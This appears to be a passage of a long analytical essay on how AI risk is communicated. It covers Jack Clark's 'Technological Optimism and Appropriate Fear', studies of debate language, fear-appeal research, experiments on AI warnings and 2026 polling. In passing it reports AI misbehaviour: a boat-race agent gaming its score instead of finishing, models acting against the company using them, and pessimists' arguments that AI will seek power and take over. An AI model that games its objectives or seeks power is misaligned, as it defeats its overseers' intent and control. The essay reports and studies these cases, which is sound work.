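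Confessing fear is the most personal device. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic and its head of policy, told a conference that he was "deeply afraid" in a speech published as *Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear* (Clark, 2025). Such a confession describes only the speaker's feelings, but listeners tend to assume that someone who knows the technology well has good grounds for fear. They are sometimes right, but an expert's fear can also be unfounded. A critic can reasonably treat the fear as a reason to ask for the speaker's arguments and judge them.

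### Devices that reassure

Ridicule sometimes contains an argument. Andrew Ng's remark about overpopulation on Mars relied on the danger being far off. The word "doomer" contains almost no argument, and suggests that people hold the belief because of their temperament. Ridicule appeals to people who dislike grand language. In *Method, Mind, and Morality*, Anthis, Brynjolfsson and Evans (2026) quote an AI professional they call Sergio on his response to "catastrophic" and other big words: "I switch off completely". His reaction may be a sensible defence against salesmen, but it would also make him miss a true warning.

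Calling a scenario "science fiction" is often accurate, since novelists and film-makers have imagined machines destroying humanity for a century, but it also suggests that the idea has no other support. Submarines and Moon landings appeared in fiction first too, so an idea's origin doesn't settle whether it is true. The phrase is a fair criticism when the details of a warning come from a plot, such as a computer that suddenly wakes up and hates people, rather than from anything known about AI systems. The Federal Reserve Bank of Dallas, in an analysis that Clark quotes in the same newsletter as his speech, called extinction by malevolent machines a recurring theme in science fiction and added that scientists in the field take it seriously.

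Amodei criticises some campaigners for language reminiscent of science fiction, but he opens his own essay with a scene from the film *Contact* and heads his section on loss of control with a line from the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*. He also thinks fiction could contribute to the danger, because developers train AI models on many stories in which AI rebels, and these stories might shape the models' expectations about their own behaviour.

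The fullest case for treating AI as an ordinary tool is the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*, by the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor. They mean the title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a recommendation for how to treat AI. People who say AI is "just a tool" rarely separate these claims. Someone can agree that today's AI is a tool, and that people should stay in control of it, while doubting that future systems will be as easy to control.

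Comparing AI with an ordinary product can also make it look worse. In April 2025 Clark commented on a Google DeepMind paper about long-term risks, in a passage quoted on programmer Simon Willison's blog. He imagined Ford announcing that it could not rule out its cars deciding to run over crowds of people, and calling this "a long-term research challenge". No regulator would let Ford sell such a car. Calling AI a normal product therefore raises the question of why it should not meet normal product standards.

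Executives and sceptics both call AI safety "an engineering problem". Taken literally, this means that the problem is technical and that work could solve it, which many frightened researchers also believe. The phrase also suggests that competent people have the problem under control. Engineers usually learn from failures, for instance by studying a collapsed bridge before building the next one, but that works only if people survive the early failures and can correct them. Speakers who have argued that AI will develop gradually enough for this can fairly use the phrase. Others who use it are assuming an answer to the main question, which is whether early failures will be survivable and correctable.

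### Jack Clark's "Technological Optimism and Appropriate Fear"

Clark gave his speech at The Curve, an AI conference in Berkeley, and published it in his newsletter on 13 October 2025. He begins by recalling that as a child he feared the shapes in his dark bedroom were creatures. When he turned on the light, he saw a pile of clothes on a chair, a bookshelf or a lampshade. He says humanity is now that child, except that when we turn on the light we find real creatures. He calls AI "a real and mysterious creature, not a simple and predictable machine".

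This contrast leaves out the possibility that AI is a complicated and unpredictable machine. Stock markets and large computer networks surprise the people who run them, but nobody thinks they are alive. Most of Clark's evidence fits that description at least as well as it fits a creature. He cites Anthropic's report on its model Claude Sonnet 4.5, which showed a jump in signs of "situational awareness", behaviour suggesting that a model can recognise that it is an AI system. He also says developers grow these systems more than they design them, and likens the result to a hammer that comes off the production line and remarks on being a hammer.

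Clark's best example is a boat in a video game. In 2016 he and Amodei, who both worked at OpenAI, described an AI agent they had trained to score points in a boat race. The agent learned to score by steering through a barrel worth many points, bouncing off walls, catching fire and going round again, and it never finished the race. Clark sees no difference between that boat and a language model trained on an imperfect measure of helpfulness. The example shows how a system can pursue what its designers measured instead of what they wanted. But nobody would call the boat program a creature, so the danger it illustrates does not depend on AI being one.

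After the speech, members of the audience asked whether his argument required AI systems to be truly self-aware. In a preamble to the published text, Clark reports answering that self-awareness is "not load-bearing at all". He is frightened because something complex is happening inside these systems that nobody can fully explain or predict, whether or not it involves awareness. This position is much more defensible than parts of the speech, in which he stares at the pile of clothes and is "sure it is coming to life". He also says that AI is increasingly self-aware and will therefore "surely eventually" think about how it might want to be designed. A few sentences later he makes the far weaker claim that he cannot rule this out. But because the preamble comes first, readers see his qualification about self-awareness before the imagery.

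Clark's bedroom story also portrays his opponents unfavourably. He says that people who regard AI as a machine "desperately want to believe" it, and that some are spending huge sums to persuade everyone else. He attributes their opinion to wishful thinking and money without answering their reasons. People who call his side "doomers" do much the same. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, replied by accusing Anthropic of fear-mongering to shape regulation.

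Clark never defines "appropriate fear", but the story implies that fear is inappropriate if it disappears on closer inspection, as when a child turns on the light and is no longer afraid of a shape. Clark says his fear of AI has grown as he has looked more closely. He was a technology journalist before he joined OpenAI, describes himself as sceptical by nature, and came to his view after a decade of watching larger systems acquire new abilities. He defends his fear well by giving reasons that critics can dispute. The two main ones are that developers cannot reliably give AI the goals they intend, and that AI has begun to help build its successors. A few years earlier AI was useless for developing AI, then it sped up programmers slightly, and by 2025 it was improving parts of the next system.

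Fear of AI can be justified but too strong or too weak, and Clark gives little guidance on how much is appropriate. He says he is "deeply afraid" in the middle of the speech and "a little frightened" at the end, and he states no probability of disaster. Ingram (2025), in *Should we be afraid of AI?*, remarks that Clark reached no firm conclusion about how imminent the danger was. Clark calls himself a technological optimist, but he mainly means that he thinks very powerful AI is possible and may arrive soon, which is one reason he is afraid.

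Clark's requests are mild compared with his imagery. He wants AI companies to listen to labour groups, social groups and religious leaders, and he urges the public to force the companies to release data on employment, harm to mental health and children, and misaligned systems. He does not ask for a pause. Even people who doubt that AI is the creature he describes could support all of these requests, but those who believe it might find them inadequate. Clark answers that a crisis will surely come and that policymakers will then need good information and prepared ideas.

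### What studies of the language have found

Clark's contrast between a creature and a machine resembles a division found throughout the debate. In *Why They Disagree*, Koçak, Puranam and Truong (2026) analysed 493 episodes of the Lex Fridman podcast, a series of long interviews, released from 2018 to 2026. They used AI models to summarise what each guest said about AI's risks and effects and to break it into conclusions and supporting premises. Two models worked separately and a third combined their results. Of the 1,943 conclusions, 209 concerned existential risk, of which 87 were optimistic, 106 pessimistic and 16 neutral.

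The researchers then paired every optimistic argument about existential risk with every pessimistic one from a different speaker. The models judged the conclusions contradictory in 82% of the 9,182 pairs, compared with 37% for arguments about jobs and 26% for arguments about human relationships. For each contradictory pair, they looked for "root" disagreements, those that would remain if the speakers settled the others. The two columns below would match if people disagreed about each kind of premise as often as they used it. Definitions make up the small remainder.

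| Kind of premise | Share of premises used | Share of root disagreements |
|---|---|---|
| Cause and effect | 28.6% | 40.1% |
| Forecasts | 10.7% | 25.7% |
| Current facts | 38.6% | 19.0% |
| Values | 16.6% | 11.1% |

Optimists and pessimists disagree mostly about what AI will do and why, and much less about present facts or what would be good. Yann LeCun and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy, for example, both regard extinction as unacceptable. LeCun expects AI to advance gradually and people to develop countermeasures, such as personal assistants that block manipulative AI the way a filter blocks spam. Yampolskiy replies that there is no second chance after an extinction. He compares permanent control of superintelligence to a perpetual motion machine, because it would require extremely complex software to have no faults for a century or more. This comparison is also a rhetorical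 device, since it presents the claim that the task is extraordinarily hard as if it were as certain as a law of physics.

The pessimists' most common argument, made by 12 speakers, was that a misaligned superintelligence would pursue goals with no place for people. Ten optimists argued that there is no credible path to superintelligence soon. Others argued that because people design AI, it lacks the drives that evolution gave animals. Koçak and colleagues summarise the division as emergence versus design. "Creature" and "tool" are vivid names for the two sides, so a speaker who uses either word has already taken a position on the central question.

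Pessimistic conclusions also rested on slightly more premises than optimistic ones, 5.85 against 5.47 on average. This counts a little against the idea that people who give warnings substitute emotion for argument, at least when an interviewer gives them several hours. The study provides little evidence about tone itself, because the models worked from summaries, which probably removed heated wording. It also covers only one podcast's guests. Speakers often left their values unstated, and the models had to infer 42.5% of the value premises, so disagreement about values may be greater than the study found. Koçak and colleagues answer that opposing experts who spent months discussing AI risk in a separate project also found that they disagreed mainly about causes and forecasts.

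Anthis and colleagues studied how such language spreads by using software to find clusters of related words in 371,312 English-language newspaper articles from 2018 to 2024 and about 1.4 million posts by verified Twitter accounts from 2018 to 2023. In the Twitter cluster they labelled "existential risk", the closest words were "take over", "destroy", "utopia", "singularity" and "wipe out", so words about paradise and extinction appeared in similar contexts. They also conducted 57 interviews with AI professionals in 2021 and 2023. When discussing the morality of AI, the interviewees tended to stress either its benefits or its risks, seldom both.

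Anthis and colleagues suggest that audiences simplify a careful warning as they pass it on. "Superintelligence is coming, so we need strict regulation" may become "superintelligence is coming", which excites investors and speeds up the development that the speaker wanted to slow. Their example is Eliezer Yudkowsky, whose warnings Sam Altman described in 2023 as critical in the decision to start OpenAI. They present this simplification as a plausible mechanism and did not measure how often it happens. Their interviewees were volunteers recruited through LinkedIn, so they may not represent the profession.

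Technical words can mislead even when nobody has simplified them. In *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse*, LaCroix, Mallory and Luccioni (2026) coined "glosslighting" for using a term in a way that evokes its richer everyday meaning, while keeping the option of retreating to its narrow technical one. In ordinary speech an "agent" has intentions and can deserve blame, but in AI the word may refer to a program that repeatedly calls a language model and other software until it meets a stopping condition. "Reasoning" may mean producing intermediate text before an answer. LaCroix and colleagues do not think glosslighting requires an intent to deceive, because funders, journalists and companies reward exciting terms whatever the speaker has in mind.

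Their paper is a philosophical analysis of selected examples, so it cannot show how common the practice is or how many people it misleads. It is mainly about hype, but the idea applies equally to warnings and reassurance. Clark, for example, says "creature" to his audience and, when questioned, appeals to complexity without explaining it. Among reassuring words, "alignment" suggests harmony between AI and human values, although developers usually test for something far narrower. "Tool" suggests an object that does nothing until someone picks it up, but this software can work unattended for hours. Replacing every loaded word with a technical one would not solve the problem, because most people would not understand the result, but speakers can at least say which meaning they intend and keep to it.

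### Plain warnings and measured warnings

People who think AI could destroy humanity disagree about how to say so. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) favours saying it outright, and Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, MIRI's president, titled their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. They argue that a superintelligence would kill everyone if it were built with anything like present methods and understanding, and they want an international agreement to prevent anyone from building one.

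One argument for plain speech is honesty. Someone who expects extinction but speaks publicly of "challenges that need careful management" misleads people about their own opinion, as Coxon accused executives of doing. Plain speech also makes the proposed remedy easier to understand. A worldwide halt would be an absurd response to biased hiring software, so a listener who has heard only about such harms will think the campaigners unreasonable or suspect a hidden motive. Soares added a third argument in a 2025 essay, "A case for courage, when speaking of AI danger". He wrote that listeners take their cue from the speaker's manner, so if the speaker seems embarrassed by the idea of extinction, they will find it embarrassing too. He based this largely on his own conversations, including some with politicians, which are weak evidence about audiences in general.

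Amodei argues for measured language in "The Adolescence of Technology". Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommends the essay more for its remedies than for its warnings. Amodei's first rule for discussing risk is to "avoid doomerism". He uses the word for the belief that doom is inevitable, which he considers false and self-fulfilling, and more broadly for "thinking about AI risks in a quasi-religious way". He recalls that in 2023 and 2024 some of the least sensible voices became the most prominent, used language that put people off, and demanded extreme measures without evidence to justify them. He thinks this made a backlash inevitable, and that by 2025 politicians were talking mainly about AI's opportunities even though the real danger had come closer.

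His other rules are to acknowledge uncertainty and to intervene "as surgically as possible", with simple regulations that impose no more burden than necessary. He accepts that evidence of a concrete and imminent danger may justify stronger action. He also rejects prophecies of salvation for the same reasons as prophecies of doom.

This argument is weakest on history. Amodei offers no evidence that alarming language caused the backlash, and later in the essay he explains the failure of regulation differently, saying that AI is worth trillions of dollars a year, so even the simplest restraints meet resistance. If money is the main obstacle, a calmer tone would not have removed it. He is right that announcing certain doom can discourage people from trying to prevent it, but that objection does not apply to Yudkowsky and Soares, who say that people can survive by not building superintelligence.

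Amodei also disagrees with them on substance. He describes the pessimists as arguing that developers train AI to achieve many kinds of goals, that gaining power helps with nearly all of them, and that AI will therefore learn to seek power and eventually take it from humanity. He replies that they treat a vague conceptual argument as proof. They assume that AI single-mindedly pursues one coherent goal, he says, while Anthropic's researchers have found that models absorb a wide range of humanlike personalities from their training text. He still thinks that some models could develop strange and destructive behaviour that persists, and that the danger doesn't depend on any single account of how this happens.

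Much of the dispute over tone comes from this difference in belief. Someone who thinks disaster is nearly certain would understate their view if they wrote as Amodei does, and someone who thinks humanity's odds are good would exaggerate if they used MIRI's title. A warning is measured if it matches what the speaker believes and can support, so no single tone is right for everyone who is worried.

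In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, the Substack writer thezvi objects that Amodei narrows the range of acceptable proposals by rebuking anyone who speaks too plainly or sounds too weird, and that he does this to present himself as the reasonable person between two extremes. The objection has some force. Amodei's term "quasi-religious" describes people's state of mind without refuting their arguments, which makes it a polite form of ridicule. Taking a middle position also doesn't show that he is right, because the truth may lie near one extreme.

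Amodei's own language is not consistently calm. In his essay, he wants to "jolt people awake", hears "the clock ticking down", and ends by warning that humanity may "succumb to slavery and destruction". He says that nothing in the essay is meant to communicate certainty or even likelihood, yet he also writes that there is "a very strong chance" of powerful AI within a few years. Readers may not notice his careful qualifications. Quartz described the essay as an "urgent, sweeping" warning delivered from a podium built out of venture capital.

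Other people worried about AI would rather start with nearer harms, such as lost jobs, chatbots that damage children, or data centres that raise electricity bills. These harms have identifiable victims, and voters can do something about them locally. Campaigners for this approach point to Britain, where the death of Molly Russell, a teenager who had seen a lot of self-harm material online, helped build support for a much broader internet safety law. Rules on testing, incident reporting and outside inspection could likewise start with familiar harms and later apply to more dangerous systems.

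A law written for one problem may not address another. Limits on chatbots for children would do little to stop a company from using AI to build a superintelligence internally. A campaigner who talks about electricity bills to prevent extinction can also be accused of hiding a motive. In his speech, Clark suggests that AI developers share their worries with far more people, ask those people about their own concerns, and build policy from the answers. Developers who did this would not have to hide their fear of extinction or insist that everyone else share it.

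### Whether extreme warnings encourage violence

Some critics fear that extreme warnings will lead listeners to violence. A listener may become convinced that a few identifiable people are about to kill everyone, and most moral codes permit force against a person who is about to kill. If lawful remedies also seem too slow, that listener may see an attack on a laboratory or an executive as self-defence.

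Yudkowsky gave such critics something to quote in 2023, when he wrote in *Time* that governments should be willing to destroy a rogue data centre by airstrike. He was describing how states might enforce an international ban, and he has rejected violence by individuals. The distinction matters because every law ultimately relies on the state's power to enforce it, but it is easily lost when people repeat only the word "airstrike".

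In November 2025 OpenAI told staff in San Francisco to stay in their offices after a reported threat from someone previously associated with Stop AI, a protest group. In April 2026 an attacker threw a Molotov cocktail at Altman's home in the same city. Prosecutors alleged that the man they charged carried a document that discussed AI's danger to humanity and advocated killing AI executives. Altman called for less heated rhetoric, and PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to frontier development, condemned the attack.

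If the allegation is correct, the attacker shared the belief that AI threatens humanity. A milder warning might not have stopped him, because he could have reached the same belief from a calm technical paper. Many millions of people have heard that AI could kill everyone, and very few have attacked anybody. But the rarity of attacks does not make concern about tone unreasonable, because even one can be lethal.

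People who defend plain warnings reply that a warning can be true even if it might be misused, and that keeping quiet about a real danger could lead to far more deaths. They also deny that their beliefs justify violence. They argue that force is defensible only if it can prevent the harm, and that hurting one executive would leave the other companies, the chips and the published research in place. It would also discredit everyone who had asked for a lawful slowdown. Amodei makes a related point about regulation, writing that treating no action as too extreme "simply leads to backlash".

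This reply is sound, but it depends on reasoning that a desperate person may not follow. Speakers can lower the risk without softening their estimate of the danger. They can criticise what companies do without calling individual engineers murderers, and name lawful actions that would help. The most dangerous message is that catastrophe is certain and that no legitimate action can prevent it.

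## What frightening messages do to the people who hear them

The dispute over tone is partly about psychology. Soares expects people to take a plain warning more seriously, while Amodei expects extreme language to put them off. Psychologists have studied fear appeals since the 1950s, mainly in campaigns about smoking, road safety and disease. Several teams have now run experiments with warnings about AI.

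### From threat to action or avoidance

In 1992 the communication researcher Kim Witte proposed the extended parallel process model to explain why the same frightening message leads some people to act and others to avoid the subject. In her account, a listener makes two judgements, one after the other.

The listener first judges how bad the harm would be and how likely it is to affect them. If it seems trivial or unlikely, they lose interest. Someone who thinks superintelligence is impossible, for example, stops at this point and has no fear to deal with.

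A listener who feels threatened then judges their ability to respond. Witte divides this into response efficacy, the belief that a recommended action would prevent the harm, and self-efficacy, the belief that one can carry it out. A smoker may be certain both that quitting prevents cancer and that they cannot quit.

If the listener thinks they can respond, they try to control the danger, for instance by booking a medical test. If they think they can't, they try to control their fear instead. They may avoid the subject (Witte calls this defensive avoidance), deny the danger or decide that the speaker is manipulating them. According to the model, making the message more frightening only strengthens these reactions in people who see no way to respond.

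An extinction warning such as Jacob Coxon's describes the most severe harm possible, but he asked only lab researchers to act. Other readers could easily write to a legislator, so their self-efficacy is high. But their response efficacy is low, because one letter seems unlikely to stop a race between companies and countries. The model predicts that many readers who believe such a warning will soon stop thinking about it. An engineer at a frontier lab can refuse a project, sign a letter or resign, so the same warning may lead that engineer to act.

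Campaigners should therefore attach to their warnings a request that seems likely to achieve something, such as asking people to ring a particular senator before a vote on a particular bill. Some people who ignore or mock extinction warnings may be controlling their fear, but others have judged the threat to be small. Both groups can behave the same way, so this behaviour doesn't show that someone is secretly afraid.

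### How well fear appeals work on average

*Appealing to Fear* (2015), by Melanie Tannenbaum and colleagues, combined results from 248 samples containing 27,372 people. Taking attitudes, intentions and behaviour together, it compared people who had received a fear appeal with people who had received a milder message or none. The average effect was 0.29 standard deviations, which researchers usually call small. If the scores follow a bell curve, about 61% of people who received the fear appeal would score above the comparison group's average, compared with 50% if the appeal had no effect.

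Fear appeals worked better when they included advice on avoiding the danger, as Witte would expect. Those without advice still had a positive effect on average, and Tannenbaum and colleagues found no circumstances in which fear appeals backfired.

Gerjo Kok and colleagues objected in *Ignoring Theory and Misinterpreting Evidence* (2018) that an overall average cannot test a theory about how threat and efficacy combine. A proper test varies threat and efficacy separately and measures behaviour rather than intentions, which people often fail to act on. Few experiments do both. Members of the same group reanalysed some that did and found that a greater threat changed behaviour only among people with high efficacy.

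This objection is especially important for AI because health campaigners typically warn people about a personal danger that they can reduce by themselves, whereas nobody can prevent an AI catastrophe alone. If Kok and colleagues are right, an extinction warning that doesn't ask people to do anything useful may not change their behaviour, even if it changes their attitudes. The warning should still have a small positive effect if Tannenbaum and colleagues are right. Both groups relied mainly on studies of health and safety, and their results may not apply to a danger that no one has experienced.

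Research on climate change offers a closer comparison, because individuals also have little power over that danger. In *Addressing Climate Change with Behavioral Science* (2024), Madalina Vlasceanu, Kimberly Doell and colleagues tested 11 short interventions on 59,440 people in 63 countries. A "doom and gloom" message about the consequences of warming increased people's willingness to share climate information on social media by about 12 percentage points, the largest increase of any intervention.

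The researchers also gave participants a tedious number-sorting task and had real trees planted in return for the pages they completed. People who had read the gloomy message did less of this work than the control group, and none of the 11 interventions led people to do more. A frightening message can therefore spread widely while making its readers less willing to make an effort, so the 165 million views of Coxon's thread are poor evidence that it moved people to act.

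### How warnings about AI change beliefs

The largest experiments on AI warnings are by Hoes and Gilardi, political scientists at the University of Zurich. *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025) reports three online experiments with 10,800 people in total: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. One group read five news headlines about AI as an existential threat, each with a short introduction. Other groups read about immediate harms or about benefits, and a control group read nothing. Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real headlines in the style of The New York Times so that differences in style would not affect the answers.

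Participants then rated how likely AI was to cause, or be capable of causing, various outcomes. On a five-point scale, the existential headlines raised the average rating for catastrophic outcomes by 0.28 points in the first experiment and 0.25 in the third, or about 7% and 6% of the scale's range. On a ten-point scale in the third experiment, the increase was 0.31 points, which was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of hypotheses tested.

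The study was large and had a control group, so it is good evidence that a few headlines can slightly change beliefs. But people answered immediately after reading, so the effect may have faded within days. The question also combined what AI could do with what it probably would do. Hoes and Gilardi noticed this after the first experiment and added separate questions about likelihood and impact.

Longer texts can have a larger effect. In *Does Anthropomorphic Language Impact Public Perceptions of AI?*, Hou, Hao and colleagues (2026) mainly studied whether describing AI as something that "thinks" or "decides" changes what readers believe about it. They also gave 100 Americans a "Doomsday" packet of seven or eight pages and kept the answers of the 97 who passed a reading test. The packet contained excerpts from the Center for AI Safety's overview of catastrophic risks, a newspaper article about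 Geoffrey Hinton leaving Google, and Anthropic's research on AI models that act against the company using them.

These readers became less positive about AI's effect on society. Their average rating fell from 2.25 to 1.85, a tenth of the width of the five-point scale. Their confidence in safety testing fell from 2.17 to 1.85. The Bayes factor, which measures how much better the data fit a real change than no change, was about 147,000 for social impact and 37 for safety testing. Hou and colleagues treat anything above 10 as strong evidence. The packet did not clearly change readers' fear that people would lose control of AI, although loss of control was one of its main subjects.

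The result for loss of control is hard to interpret because the researchers asked different questions before and after the reading. They first asked whether people might come to rely too much on AI, and afterwards whether people might become unable to turn it off, which is a more extreme claim and so attracts less agreement. Average agreement fell in the Doomsday group, but it fell further among people who read neutral packets about AI. The Doomsday packet may therefore have increased fear of losing control even though agreement fell after people read it.

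The neutral packets also make the other two results more convincing, because their readers became slightly more positive about AI's effect on society and more confident in safety testing, while the Doomsday readers moved the other way. In Witte's model, a text that makes readers doubt safety testing may lower their response efficacy while raising their sense of threat, since testing is one of the main remedies that people who warn about AI propose.

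Describing AI in human terms made little difference to the other 718 participants. Hou and colleagues pooled the packets on language models with those on recommendation systems and found evidence against a meaningful effect on 12 of their 13 measures. This suggests that Jack Clark's evidence may change minds more than his word "creature", at least in a single sitting. However, the comparison is loose because his speech was far more dramatic than the edited explanatory articles in the experiment.

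Larger changes followed a live event, but the evidence about their cause is weaker. On 11 March 2026 Nate Soares gave a 13-minute talk at Harvard based on *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. The physicist Greg Kestin then questioned him for about 35 minutes, raising counterarguments, and the audience also asked questions. Kestin and Soares surveyed the audience before and after the event and reported the results in *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*. About 180 people attended, and they could match both sets of answers for 89.

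The mean estimate of the chance that AI would cause extinction or severe, permanent disempowerment rose from 50.5% to 56.9%, assuming that companies could develop AI largely unimpeded. The median rose more, from 50% to 70%, partly because people chose among seven ranges and the median could only jump from the middle of one range to the middle of the next. Of the 89 people, 54 did not change their answer, 29 raised it and six lowered it.

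People who knew little about the subject changed their estimates most. Of the 15 who said they had heard or read a little about it, nine raised their estimate and none lowered it. Of the ten who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it. Neither group need be irrational, since the pattern could arise because people who already know the arguments learn less from hearing them again. Ten experts are too few to show that experts in general respond differently.

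The survey had no control group, so nobody knows how much the answers would have changed after an hour's talk on another subject. Some people may have raised their estimates because they had just listened to a speaker who clearly wanted them to. Soares also had an interest in the outcome because he co-wrote both the book and the study. These problems don't make the reported numbers false, but the audience was self-selected, so the results cannot show how the same talk would affect the public.

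### Which warnings people find most compelling

Another experiment tested whether people respond more strongly to an individual victim than to statistics. The researchers recruited 1,794 people from the United States, Britain and Australia and measured their concern about AI before and after they read one short story. The stories were about biased facial recognition, deepfakes (realistic fake images or recordings), harmful chatbots and chemical weapons designed with AI. Each had one version about an identifiable person and another that gave the scale of the problem in numbers.

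Readers' concern rose after every story, but more after the versions with an individual victim. Readers also found those versions more vivid, and a statistical analysis suggested that vividness explained the difference. That explanation is less certain than the main result, because the researchers did not vary vividness independently of the victim.

A victim does not have to be real to move readers. The most compelling story of all was an invented one about a person killed by a nerve agent that AI had helped to design. This technique might therefore work for extinction, though it seems badly suited to a danger that has not happened and would kill everybody. Speakers have an obvious temptation to tell vivid stories, because these raise concern whether the danger is common, rare or imaginary. Such a story can mislead people about how likely the danger is even if every detail is plausible.

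Campaigners want people to act as well as to be concerned. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition or contacting a representative. They wrote 18 messages, three on each of six themes. Each person answered 15 questions, each time picking the most and least compelling of four messages. This method, called maximum difference scaling, stops people from giving every message a high score.

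Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children and then weapons of mass destruction. Messages about inequality, mental health and existential risk did worst, with existential risk last overall. Existential risk ranked last or second-last in most demographic groups, and its highest rank was fourth of six, among people aged 18 to 24.

Trippenbach and colleagues give three psychological reasons for this. People avoid reminders of their own death, they underestimate how fast exponential growth is, and they engage less with dangers unconnected to their own lives. Their message test cannot show which reason is right, but one result counts against the first. Messages about weapons of mass destruction also remind people of death, yet they did better than messages about extinction. The third reason fits the results more easily, since most people have a job or know a child.

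Extinction messages ranked last in this test, but the method measures only relative appeal, so every message could have increased people's willingness to act, or none could have. Respondents also only predicted their own behaviour, and the climate experiment showed how much a message's effects on easy and effortful actions can differ. In focus groups, people said they cared about jobs, the top-ranked theme, but tended to see retraining as their own responsibility, so even that theme may not lead to political action.

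Each theme had only three messages, so one badly written message could also lower a theme's score. Trippenbach and colleagues found that this happened with mental health, where a single line about a chatbot therapist pulled the average down. Two of the four authors work for the Seismic Foundation, which wants to mobilise the public on AI risks, and they accept that extinction is a real possibility. Their result is more credible in one respect, because it is unwelcome to many of their allies. But the survey took place in October 2025, and people may rank the messages differently after the events of 2026.

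### The distraction claim

In June 2023, weeks after the Center for AI Safety's statement, Nature claimed in an editorial that talk of future AI risks distracts from present ones. *Big bang, low bar* quotes the editorial's demand that people stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today".

*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues, 2025) collects arguments from Nature's editors and other critics. The editors argued that talk of all-powerful AI encourages countries to race for it, which attracts investment and weakens calls for regulation. They also argued that such talk lets a small group of technologists and executives dominate the discussion. Timnit Gebru has questioned why people who invest heavily in AI should be the ones warning of its dangers. Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist at the Santa Fe Institute, considers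 extinction very unlikely and says that focusing on it takes attention from more important matters.

Much of this rests on the reasonable premise that attention is limited. A newspaper has limited space on its front page, a parliamentary committee can hold only so many hearings, and a foundation that funds research on superintelligence cannot spend the same money on auditing welfare algorithms. People also take cues from one another about what matters, so a dramatic subject can crowd out others even if nobody intends it to.

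*How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that the British House of Lords called apocalyptic concerns exaggerated and warned that they must not distract policymakers from nearer dangers such as cyberattacks and child abuse material. The article adds that wealthy people in the global North may worry about future suffering while ignoring people in poorer countries whom AI already harms.

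Swoboda and colleagues restate the argument in two steps. First, talk of existential risk increases hype and investment, gives executives a dominant role in policy, and turns public debate and legislation towards the future. Second, these effects distract people from present harms. They object that critics have not shown that such talk has the effects described in the first step. Investment in generative AI rose nearly eightfold from 2022 to reach $25.2 billion, but the success of ChatGPT explains the rise more simply than warnings of extinction do. More investment could also fund work on present harms.

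The objection is fair, but it shows only that critics have not proved their claim, which may still be true. One of the researchers, Risto Uuk, works at the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 letter calling for a pause, so the team is not neutral either.

Hoes and Gilardi tested one version of the claim, that extinction headlines make people less concerned about immediate harms such as bias, misinformation and job losses. They compared people who had read the headlines with a control group that had read nothing.

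| Rating of immediate harms | Experiment | Change after extinction headlines | Significant after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | February 2024 | +0.18 | Yes |
| AI's capability to cause them (1–5) | June 2024 | +0.12 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | May 2024 | +0.36 | No |
| Likelihood within ten years (1–10) | June 2024 | +0.07 | No |
| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | May 2024 | −0.42 | Narrowly not |
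| Impact if they occurred (1–10) | June 2024 | +0.11 | No |

Most of the changes are the opposite of what the distraction claim predicts. In February, people who had read about extinction also thought AI slightly more capable of causing immediate harms, perhaps because a warning about one danger makes a technology seem more dangerous in general. The exception is the fall in perceived impact in May, which is probably a chance result because it narrowly missed statistical significance after correction and did not recur in the larger June experiment. People in every group rated immediate harms as more likely than existential ones.

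The experiments are therefore strong evidence that reading about extinction does not make individuals care less about present harms, at least in the short term. Hoes cautiously said in the University of Zurich's *Current AI Risks More Alarming than Apocalyptic Future Scenarios* that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones. That wording fits the evidence better than the flat denial in the study's title.

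Critics of extinction talk are often more worried about its effect on institutions than on individual opinion. Rating scales cannot settle that question, because a survey participant can give extinction and existing harms the same high score, while an editor with limited space has to choose which to cover. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly notes that Hoes and Gilardi's result leaves open what happens to funding, expertise, policy agendas and regulators' attention. It cites Domínguez Hernández and colleagues, who argue that influential governance agendas can make documented harms less visible.

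The evidence is mixed on whether extinction warnings draw lawmakers' time away from present harms. President Biden's executive order on AI, issued in October 2023 after months of such warnings, also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. A few days later the British government held an international summit on AI safety at Bletchley Park, where three of the four round tables on risks covered subjects related to existential risk and one covered democracy, rights and fairness. The organisers said that other national and international bodies were already dealing with present harms. Even if so, the summit shows that extinction can take up most of the time at a prominent meeting.

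Funding for work on AI's current harms has not obviously collapsed. In August 2023 the Ford Foundation gave $1.33 million to the Algorithmic Justice League, which campaigns against biased AI, and $1.1 million to Gebru's research institute. In 2021 it had given them $570,000 and $1 million, over longer periods. In November 2023, ten American foundations promised more than $200 million for work on current harms. However, foundations take months to decide on grants, and these organisations might have received more if nobody had been talking about extinction.

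Press coverage is even harder to assess. Google searches for "algorithmic bias" rose after the warnings of spring 2023, but interest in AI as a whole was rising too, and searches do not measure what newspapers print. A better test would count articles in the same newspapers over several years and check whether coverage of present harms fell when coverage of extinction rose. Even then, the extinction stories might have taken space from stories unrelated to AI.

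### What Americans told pollsters in September 2026

Several organisations polled Americans soon after Coxon's resignation and Amodei's essay. Their results look similar in headlines, but they asked about different things.

Public First conducted its poll for Politico from 13 to 15 September. According to The Blaze, 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk and 26% a moderate one. Politico added these together to report that 63% think AI could destroy humanity one day. Common Dreams described this as fear in its headline, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity*. But respondents had judged how large the risk was, without percentages to guide them, and had not described how they felt about it.

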